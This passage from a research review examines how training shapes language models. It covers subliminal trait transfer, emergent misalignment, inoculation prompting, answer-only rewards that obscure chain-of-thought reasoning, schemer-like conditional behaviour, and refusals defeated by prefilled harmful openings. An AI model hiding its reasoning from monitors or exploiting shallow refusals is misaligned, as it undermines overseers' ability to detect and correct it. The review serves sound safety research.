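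Blank and colleagues similarly found no subliminal learning with full fine-tuning or with plain SGD. They traced SGD's failure to a few weights with very large gradients, which drown out a small but consistent signal. Adam preserves the signal because it scales each weight's update separately.

Tang, Anand and Paulo contradict both claims in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). Using Pythia, a language model with 160 million weights, they transferred preferences with full fine-tuning and plain SGD, although SGD needed a much higher learning rate. They also found that the teacher and student don't need to share starting weights. They measured transfer by counting how many students preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

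| What teacher and student share (Pythia models, except the last row) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

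Chance alone would produce far fewer such students in every row. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but they make it much stronger, as the theorem would suggest. Some of the transfer that remains without them may depend only on how often the teacher produces each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only its overall frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo, a model with a billion weights. Earlier work on chat models found that similar scrambling removed nearly all of the effect.

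Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding noise to the weights that teacher and student shared strengthened the transfer, by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. Noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on meaning, as it would if a teacher that loves cats wrote more nines because people say cats have nine lives. They conclude that accidental connections in the weights account for much of the transfer. They also found that students copied a steering vector only if the teacher had a vector added to its activations, and not if it was given an instruction, which conflicts with Blank and colleagues. The two groups computed their vectors differently, which may explain part of the conflict. It would not explain why Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe raised the same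 model family's preference for the target animal to almost 100%.

Madl considers the competing accounts compatible because different traits pass from teacher to student in different ways. In one test, Madl excluded a company or product name from the loss, but the student's average probability of producing it still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its earlier level. The preference spread through closely related words, and in one model, editing the output layer to separate the name from those words stopped this. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, passed through the inner layers instead. The student picked up about 0.63 of the teacher's effect, and four audits did not detect it.

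Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, found that the Adam optimiser's running average of recent gradients can hold a trait's influence after the data that caused it are gone. Copying only this average from one training run to another left the weights and outputs unchanged at first, but the next updates produced a growing difference in the weights. The effect on the model's preference for owls depended on later training. Under three specially designed continuations of training, the same stored influence changed the preference by −0.66, +0.01 and +0.66, measured by comparing the likelihood of the target answer with that of a reference answer. In 42 ordinary continuations, it raised the preference 29 times and lowered it 13 times.

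### Narrow bad data and broad bad behaviour

Subliminal learning transfers a trait that the teacher model already has. In emergent misalignment, the scored outputs show bad behaviour in one narrow area, and the model becomes worse in many others. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express hostile views about humanity in ordinary conversation.

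*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty vector, taken from the model before this training, to the fine-tuned model's activations reduced the misaligned rate to between 20% and 25%, so the model's internal direction for honesty was still usable.

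Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect by training on insecure code and on data in which a model cheats on its tasks. Closely matched datasets without the bad behaviour did not cause it. Training a model to give harmless but unusual answers, such as saying it likes out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused the effect, while training it to express popular tastes in art and music did not. The researchers' explanation is that the model treats the odd answers as a sign of bad intent and moves away from its usual helpful character. In kernel terms, the probabilities of strange answers about music and hostile answers about people are sensitive to some of the same weights, so training on one raises the probability of the other. Why training produces a general change in character rather than a narrow change in taste is a question about inductive bias.

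Emergent misalignment is not universal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tried to replicate it in 12 open models and found consistent misalignment across repeated runs in only two, mostly at the largest sizes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but this reversal largely disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, because two models with the same overall rate of bad answers can be misaligned in different ways.

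Emergent misalignment supports the optimists' claim that gradients reach general dispositions, since a few thousand scored answers on one topic changed how models behaved on others. If narrow bad data can make a model broadly harmful, narrow good data might make it broadly better, but these experiments don't establish that. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* explicitly makes no claim that narrow fine-tuning makes a model more aligned. Critics can reply that the developers scored only code or financial advice, so they couldn't learn from a good loss how the model behaved elsewhere.

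### The same answers under a different prompt

Developers can alter how far an update spreads without changing the answers they train on. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both everywhere. They then tried a method they call inoculation prompting, putting the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removing it after training. This time the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

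Tan and colleagues used the same method against emergent misalignment, putting the words "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in all three of their settings. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but showed far less broad misalignment. The meaning of the instruction mattered, since a placebo that resembled an effective prompt but did not mention insecure code did not help. In another test, an instruction that relied on a made-up association worked only after the researchers had taught the model that association.

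Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. Suppose the model gives the first word of a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The error signal pushing up that word's raw score is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. The capitals remain surprising, so their error signal stays large. The training answers are the same with or without the instruction, but the loss differs because the model's predictions depend on the prompt. Inoculation therefore acts at least partly through the error signal. The prompt may also change which internal units are active, and so which weights the update reaches.

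Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently tested the same idea on cheating in code, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy and toxic replies. In the coding task, they trained a small model entirely on solutions that passed the visible test by writing in the expected answer. They tried four instructions to cheat in the training prompts, and with two of them the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training. Models trained with unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, did much worse.

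Their results mostly fit the idea that the instruction works by making the bad behaviour less surprising. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions drew out any cheating before training, but they still reduced it afterwards. Sampling may have missed a rise from a tiny probability to a slightly larger one, or the smaller error signal may not be the whole explanation. The method can also be brittle. An instruction to "respond" as if the user were right was much less effective against sycophancy than an instruction to "behave" as if the user were right.

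An inoculated model may still show the unwanted behaviour under some prompts. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training, could bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that, in two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation increased compliance with explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. It also describes three other defences that made misalignment less frequent, but particular cues, including some harmless prompts, still triggered it. These results offer optimists some comfort, because a sentence of text can steer where an update goes, but they also give critics an example of a model that behaves well under ordinary prompts and badly under others. No one has shown that such a model plans anything, but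 its behaviour is conditional, as a schemer's would be.

### From scored answers to unscored reasoning

Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and might score only the final answers to keep that reasoning informative. Drori and colleagues showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that penalties on the answers alone can still change the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes how this can happen, both through the weights that reasoning and answers share and through the way reinforcement learning assigns credit.

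The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a step that makes the answer avoid a subject can make the reasoning avoid it too. The kernel between the two texts determines how much. Reinforcement learning adds a second route because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "one final reward supervises many tokens." Suppose a grader that never sees the reasoning subtracts 1 whenever the answer admits to a shortcut. If the reasoning mentions the shortcut, the answer admits it 60% of the time, and otherwise 10% of the time. Responses whose reasoning mentions the shortcut then earn −0.6 on average, and the others earn −0.1. The policy gradient multiplies the update for every token, including those in the reasoning, by the reward, so training makes the mention rarer. The model may still take the shortcut as often as before. Applying the penalty only to the answer's tokens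 would block this route, but the update could still affect the reasoning through the shared weights.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) ran a related test without penalties in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry answers with an empty space where the reasoning belonged, and counted how often the models still produced a complete reasoning text. With ordinary fine-tuning, which computed the loss on the empty space as well as the answers, two of the models stopped doing so on chemistry altogether, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. When Twist and colleagues computed the loss only on the final responses, those two models kept most of their reasoning. But Llama-R1-8B still produced valid reasoning on only 54% of chemistry questions, and Olmo-3-7B on only 53% of maths problems. The training examples still contained the empty space, so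 the models may also have learned to answer without reasoning.

Rewarding answers can also leave the reasoning in place but make it irrelevant. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. They measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at each point and checking how far the model's probability for its answer changed. This dependence fell on 19 tasks. On 18 it ended close to zero, so the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for a second model to find the answer from the reasoning alone.

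On the tasks where reasoning mattered least, the same model learned about as well when the researchers trained it to answer directly. On tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, both measures reliably improved. This resembles the difference between helpful and idle circuits, because reward on the answer strengthens reasoning that helps to produce it but does little to keep other reasoning accurate.

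Reasoning can stay readable in larger models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of the leading models of the time did not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor, and that models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor. Hard problems may help because a model that needs written reasoning to solve them has to write down the important steps. A scheming model would be harder to catch on tasks it can do without written reasoning.

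## What decides between solutions that fit the training data equally well

Training on insecure code can make a model hostile in general, but a model that wrote insecure code and stayed polite about everything else could have fit the same examples. The outcome might depend on the starting weights, the order of the training steps, a steady pressure such as weight decay, or a small difference in loss, in which case the two solutions don't fit quite equally well. Optimists and critics both rely on assumptions about which of these factors matters most.

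### A line of perfect solutions

If we train the model f(x1, x2) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 on one example, the input (1, 1) with target 1, any two weights that add up to 1 give zero loss. The output is equally sensitive to both weights on this input, so every gradient step changes them by the same amount and the difference w1 − w2 stays constant. Starting from weights (0.8, 0), where the output is 0.2 too low, training raises each weight by 0.1 and stops at (0.9, 0.1). Starting from (0, 0.8), it stops at (0.1, 0.9). Both models fit the training example exactly, but on the new input (1, 0) the first returns 0.9 and the second returns 0.1.

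Weight decay shrinks the difference between the two weights a little at every step, and the loss doesn't restore it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the difference falls by 0.1% per step, from 0.8 to 0.4 in about 700 steps and to below 0.01 in about 4,400. Both runs end at (0.4975, 0.4975), just short of (0.5, 0.5), the perfect solution with the smallest sum of squares. The starting point stops affecting the result if training lasts long enough, but a run from (0.8, 0) that stops after 700 steps is still at about (0.7, 0.3).

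Selection in this model is path-dependent only without weight decay. Decay does not always remove the influence of the starting point, though. Even with decay, the four-weight network computed different functions depending on whether it started as P or Q.

Pope's claim that a model would acquire human values early and keep them requires path dependence, meaning that the early steps of training decide the outcome. Hubinger's argument that training favours schemers because their goals are simple requires little path dependence, since simplicity can decide the outcome only if the early steps haven't already done so.

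### Networks drawn at random

Large networks have solutions that fit the training data perfectly but differ much more than these. Belrose and Pope's evidence was a set of classifiers that Tom Goldstein's group had trained to fit the training data and fail on everything else. The group's paper, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, also compares two networks with the same architecture, trained on photographs of house numbers. Both got every training photograph right, but on new photographs the ordinary network scored 97.1% and the one trained to fail scored 28.2%.

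The group's explanation is that good solutions take up far more volume than bad ones. The good solutions were flat, meaning that the loss stays low when the weights move a little, and the bad ones were sharp. Small differences in width become enormous differences in volume when there are many dimensions. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of one the group trained, a region 10% wider in every direction has about 10^11,000 times the volume. For the house numbers, the group estimated that good regions were larger than bad ones by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude, so a solution picked at random from those that fit the training data perfectly would almost never be a bad one. The group left open how to define volume so that it stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the function.

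If volume is the explanation, networks should generalise even without gradients. Researchers test this with guess and check, which draws weights at random until the network fits the training data, using only the network's outputs. In the two-weight model, suppose both weights come from a bell curve centred on zero. Guess and check then returns points along the line, scattered around (0.5, 0.5). Gradient descent from starting points drawn from the same curve gives exactly the same scatter, because it doesn't change the difference w1 − w2, which has the same distribution whether or not the weights add up to 1.

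Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared trained networks with random networks that fit the same training data, on two-class tasks such as sorting handwritten digits or film reviews. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, stopped each one as soon as it got all the training examples right, and counted how often each pattern of answers appeared on the test set. They then estimated how often the random networks would give the same pattern, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several architectures and optimisers. Among the random networks, the probabilities of different patterns varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny fraction of simple patterns with few errors had most of the probability. They concluded that SGD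 is not the main reason networks generalise, although the choice of optimiser made small, measurable differences.

Hubinger cites this work in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* as evidence for low path dependence. The two-weight model shows that agreement between gradient training and random drawing doesn't establish this. In that model the two agree perfectly, yet where each gradient run ends depends entirely on where it started. Separate runs produce similar results only if a few functions take up nearly all the volume, which is what Mingard and colleagues found on their small tasks.

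Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained networks with several optimisers that use no gradients. With few training examples, where such methods are most practical, these networks did about as well on test data as networks trained with SGD. According to the paper's subtitle, generalisation "can be explained without the implicit bias of gradient descent", meaning without gradient descent's own preference among solutions that fit the training data.

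Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement between SGD and guess and check to a poor choice of starting weights. With each method, they produced 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and guess and check 82.8%. With a standard starting scale, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Guess and check's average stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which class it picks.

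The error signal explains the difference. Large weights produce large raw scores, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network picks the right class. The error signal is about 0.27 when the right class leads by 1 point, but only about 0.00005 when it leads by 10, and training nearly stops. With smaller weights, SGD keeps pushing the boundary between the classes away from the training images, which helps on new images. Peleg and Hein also found that making networks wider improved SGD's results but hardly affected guess and check, while making them deeper hurt both.

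Two later mathematical results differ on how well guess and check generalises. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified network that must reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements. They proved that as this network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights at random and ignoring the data. For a version without nonlinear units, they also proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as the network gets deeper. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth they tested.

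Madhow and Wang (*Deep lifts*, 2026) proved that random ReLU networks that fit the training data generalise if a small network could explain the data. Suppose a network of width w and depth d is enough, and someone draws a much larger one, of width W and depth D, uniformly from all those that fit n examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error rate on new inputs is at most about w·d·W·D/n. If W is 1,000, D is 10, w is 5 and d is 3, the numerator is 150,000, much smaller than the large network's roughly 10 million weights. Intuitively, the small network can be embedded in the large one with most of the remaining weights left free, so each small solution corresponds to a huge volume of large ones. The guarantee still holds if some training labels are wrong, although the networks must fit those labels too.

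Nobody can run guess and check on a large language model, because almost no random draw of weights would fit the training data. The evidence on both sides therefore comes from small tasks and simplified mathematics, and it suggests that how much the gradient contributes depends on the shape of the network.

To the extent that guess and check matches SGD, good generalisation comes from the architecture and the check on outputs, not from gradients that reach every circuit. An optimist can still claim that training favours solutions that generalise, but can't use the claim about gradients to support it. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, though, the gradient did help, cutting the average error from about 17% to about 4%.

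If training were like drawing at random from the weights that fit the data, it would have no path, so Hubinger's story about proxies that turn into long-term goals would not apply. Critics would also lose the objection that a slightly longer-term goal earns no extra reward. The remaining question would be how much of the space of weights schemers occupy, which the more careful counting arguments address. Madhow and Wang's theorem doesn't answer it, because the theorem concerns only error on inputs from the same source as the training data, and a schemer would do well on those.

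### Movement after the loss reaches zero

Training often continues after a network fits its data, and the noise in SGD can keep the weights moving. The model f = a·b·x, trained on the single input x = 1 with target 1, fits perfectly whenever a·b = 1, including at (a, b) = (2, 0.5) and (1, 1). As in the four-weight model, each step multiplies the difference a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where η is the learning rate and r the remaining error. If the target is always exactly 1, the error soon disappears and a² − b² stops changing.

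Now suppose the target is randomly 0.5 or 1.5 at each step, with an average of 1. The size of the error is about 0.5 even when a·b equals 1. With η = 0.01, the difference a² − b² shrinks by 0.0025% per step and halves about every 28,000 steps. The weights gradually move from (2, 0.5) towards (1, 1), although the average gradient at every perfect solution is zero. The point (1, 1) is the flattest perfect solution because the output is least sensitive to the weights there. The rate of drift is proportional to η², so halving the learning rate makes the drift four times slower.

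*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) proves a general version of this result for small learning rates η. Near the set of solutions that fit the training data perfectly, noise keeps moving the weights. The loss pulls them back when they leave the set, but nothing resists movement along it, so a small average push accumulates over roughly 1/η² steps. If the noise comes from the targets, the weights drift towards flatter solutions.

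The drift can also change what a network does on new inputs. Li, Wang and Arora analysed a model in which only a few of many inputs matter. If 5 inputs out of 10,000 matter, SGD with noisy targets needs a number of examples proportional to 5 × ln(10,000), or about 46, because the noise lets the model escape the influence of its starting weights. Plain gradient descent from large starting weights needs a number proportional to 10,000.

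Language models get similar noise from the unpredictability of text, but even endless noise would leave a silent circuit where it was.

Grokking also shows that training can keep selecting between solutions after a model fits the training data perfectly. Carlsmith discusses a similar effect, double descent, and suggests that longer training may give SGD's inductive biases more time to act.

### Training runs that differ only in their random seed

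A random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. If selection is path-independent, changing the seed should make little difference. Hubinger gives an example of consistent selection in which researchers train a network to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then swap the colours. The network could have learned to sort by colour or by shape, and it always sorts by colour. As a counterexample, Hubinger cites copies of BERT, an early language model, that researchers had fine-tuned on the same data. Some pairs of copies generalised in the same way and others completely differently.

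The most thorough recent test is Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). They pretrained 278 small transformers, differing only in seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

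The final pretraining losses lay within 5% of each other, but the models' best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30. Pretraining loss did little to identify them, since only 2 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss. Success on the fine-tuning examples didn't help much either, because most models learned those well. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each with the data in different orders, the order mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for borderline models. They also recombined starting weights and data orders from different runs, and neither alone predicted the result.

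To look for the cause inside the models, Yang and Park next trained the internal activations of two models that generalised poorly to match those of one of the best models. After fine-tuning, the two reached 0.28 and 0.27. When they were instead trained to match the good model's outputs, they predicted the same next token as the good model slightly more often, but generalised no better than before. Matching activations also worked on Pythia-160M, a real language model, where copying activations from deep layers raised accuracy on two-step questions from 0.256 to 0.403.

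These experiments show that two models with nearly identical loss and outputs can respond very differently to the same later training. Critics are right that scoring outputs does not reveal such differences, but here the differences affected the later gradients, as optimists would expect. The experiments tested knowledge of geography, so they do not show whether goals vary in the same way.

Larger models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of Pythia models with between 14 million and 410 million weights, using five seeds for each size. Models trained from different seeds first became more alike as they learned overall word frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart while learning to use context, even though every model's loss was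 falling. They then slowly became more alike again, the larger ones faster, while the smallest ended up about as different as at the start. All of these models are tiny by current standards. If the trend continues, big models would be less path-dependent on ordinary text. But a schemer would reveal itself in rare situations, and the models agreed well on common words but poorly on rare ones.

The result of fine-tuning a larger model can still depend on the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs on a model with 35 billion weights, identical except for the seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a set of tests. This spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers tried. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 for one small model when only the seed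 changed. Every run in that study made the model more harmful, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

### A narrow and a broad solution to the same data

Researchers can directly compare two solutions in a large language model by studying emergent misalignment, because they can force training to find the narrow one. In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't produce the narrow solution. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and when the share was small enough to prevent this, it hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

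To get a narrow solution, the researchers added a penalty for any change in the model's answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. They compared the solutions in three ways, using three kinds of small add-on to the original weights.

| Test | Broad solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the medical data, with each add-on rescaled to its best size | Lower | Higher, and usually at a larger size |
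| Random noise added to the add-on | Loss rises slowly | Loss rises faster |
| More training without the penalty | Already the result of ordinary training | Turns back into the broad solution |

The first row shows that the two solutions do not fit equally well, because the broad one has a lower loss. Training therefore favours it even without an inductive bias. It also reaches that loss with smaller weights, which weight decay favours, and its flatness suggests that it takes up more volume. All of these factors favour the broad solution, so the comparison can't show how strong each one is.

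It is less clear why being bad at everything should help a model give bad medical advice. In the comments, a team member suggests that the narrow model needs an internal gate that detects medical questions, and that the gate sometimes fails. Cross-entropy penalises such failures heavily. Suppose the broad model gives the harmful word a probability of 0.5 on every medical question, for an average loss of 0.69. If the narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95% of the questions but 0.01 on the 5% that its gate misses, its average loss is higher, at 0.72. Another commenter doubts this explanation because language models are very good at recognising medical questions. The team had not yet tested the explanation.

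Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't lead to a different solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with 29 schedules that raised and lowered the learning rate in different ways. No run combined a similar or lower loss with clearly better behaviour on other subjects. In most of their experiments across models and datasets, broad misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They note that all the schedules may have led to the same solution, so the test doesn't rule out others that are harder to reach.

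The model's state before fine-tuning seems to matter more. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activations before the harmful training to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in later alignment scores across questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, on a synthetic dataset, misalignment spread further between subjects on tasks that the original model had learned well. On this account, a broad solution is available because pretraining and earlier fine-tuning have already built a general concept that further training can adjust. The mechanism is still uncertain, and Rao and colleagues find only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

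Like a schemer, the narrow model behaves differently depending on a cue. If training disfavours gates of this kind, it should tend to avoid schemers when an honest model fits the data equally well, which gives optimists some support. However, a schemer's gate only has to stay shut during training, which is easier than sorting questions by subject. One commenter on the post also notes that a simple disposition can produce conditional behaviour without a separate rule for each case. For example, a model that games its training might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones.

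## Whether training removes old circuits or leaves them in place

By the time safety training begins, pretraining has given the model many abilities, including some that developers don't want, such as writing insults or explaining how to break into a house. Pope and Belrose's claim that gradient descent can dismantle the circuits behind a bad plan is about circuits that already exist. Researchers can test the claim on unwanted skills by comparing a model's internals before and after training, or by checking how quickly a suppressed skill comes back.

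### Why safety training mostly changes the first few words

Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals in the same few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which has had pretraining but no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For another base model, Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught these models how a refusal continues, so safety training could make them refuse by changing only how an answer begins.

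Safety training does seem to take this shortcut. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models, which is zero when two models predict the same probabilities for the next token and grows as their predictions differ more. On harmful answers, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continued it, and the share of harmful results rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

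The error signal helps explain this. Suppose the training answer is "I cannot help with that", and the base model gives the five words probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9. The error signals on their raw scores are −0.8, −0.9, −0.4, −0.05 and −0.1, so the first two words account for about three quarters of the total error signal.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) assume that after some position in the answer, the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε. They prove that the sensitivity of the predicted probabilities to the weights at those later positions is then less than C·√(2ε), where C is a limit on how strongly the raw scores respond to the weights. If ε is 0.0002, the bound is 0.02·C. The gradient therefore comes almost entirely from the early positions, both in training on example refusals and in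 direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They also prove that if the learning rate is small enough, each step leaves the later tokens almost as predictable as before, so the gradient stays concentrated in the early positions for a fixed number of steps.

Real refusals fit the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the actual next token in answers to 256 harmful instructions. The average rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, but Lyu and colleagues count values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. With ε at 0.5 the bound is C, which rules out very little. The late gradients could still be small if the model's probabilities match how often each word comes next, because the errors then cancel over the dataset, as in pretraining.

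*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a grader scores the whole answer for harm. Young proves that each position's contribution to the gradient is a covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together, here across the possible next tokens. The first quantity is the expected harm of the finished answer once a given token is chosen, and the second is the sensitivity of that token's log-probability to the weights.

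For example, suppose an answer begins with "Sure" or "Sorry", each with probability 0.5, and that "Sure" always leads to harm and "Sorry" never does. For the raw score of "Sure", the first position contributes 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.5 × 0 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25, so training lowers that score. After "Sure", h is 1 whatever word comes next, and a constant has zero covariance with anything, so the second position contributes zero. Young calls the point at which harm is settled the harm horizon, and proves that no position beyond it contributes to the gradient. If a position still influences harm, its contribution is at most proportional to the square root of the variance in harm that it accounts for.

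The theorem assumes that harm is determined early, which is not true of a model that can still change course. Suppose that after "Sure" the model says "but" with probability 0.1 and then refuses. The second position then contributes −0.09 times the probability of "Sure" to the gradient for the raw score of "but", so training makes recovery more likely. This contribution shrinks as training makes "Sure" rarer, from −0.045 when "Sure" has probability 0.5 to −0.0009 when it has probability 0.01. Qi and colleagues make the same point informally: a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would do after a harmful opening.

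Late positions share weights with early ones, so their outputs can change even when they contribute nothing to the gradient. Young argues that these changes have nothing to do with harm, and suggests checking whether safety training makes a model any more likely than its base model to recover from a harmful opening. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B's divergence from its base model fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 late in it, so the later outputs did change somewhat. They attribute the decline to weaker gradients at later tokens, which depend on longer chains of computation. But the same weakening would occur in pretraining, where models still learn to predict late tokens well, so the explanations based on predictability and settled harm seem stronger.

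The concentration in early tokens may not be specific to refusals. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the difference between preferred and rejected answers in preference data often lies mostly in those tokens.

### Training that reaches further into the answer

Developers can change which token positions receive gradient. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made the safety-trained model differ from the base model at later positions too. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before answering it. The divergence from the base model then spreads over the whole assessment, peaks near the token that gives the decision, and fades afterwards. Young's theory would predict this, because the harm is now decided at a later position.

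The order of training may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with standard DPO. Averaged over the models tested, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly (9.0 against 3.3). Young's claim that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation, therefore looks too strong.

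Far into a harmful answer, a model may also have information that it could use to stop but doesn't. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined internal activations at different points in models' answers. The activations at the words the model was writing only weakly indicated whether the content was harmful. But when the researchers inserted tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, the activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation became clearer as the answer got longer.

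### Toxic components that stayed in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, a small language model, before and after training it to be less toxic. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then used it to find the 128 internal units whose outputs pushed most strongly towards toxic words. Each unit has one set of weights that determines when it becomes active and another that determines what it then adds to the model's internal state.

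The researchers then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights hardly changed. Every set of weights they compared, including those of the toxic units, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic units became less active because small changes across the layers shifted the internal state away from the region that triggered them. The paper concludes that the toxic abilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and the researchers could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating the units.

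Training that bypasses a circuit can keep later training from changing it. Suppose a ReLU unit that promotes toxic output is active when some internal signal exceeds 1, and the signal is 1.2 on toxic prompts. If training lowers the signal to 0.9, the unit switches off. It then receives no gradient from those prompts, so more training on them would leave it unchanged.

Later work found that the bypass was much less localised. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They set the activations of each original model's 256 most toxic units to their post-DPO values and measured how much the toxicity fell. In GPT-2 medium it fell from 0.545 to 0.465, while full DPO lowered it to 0.210, so these units accounted for about 24% of the effect. In Gemma-2-2B they accounted for only about 2.5%.

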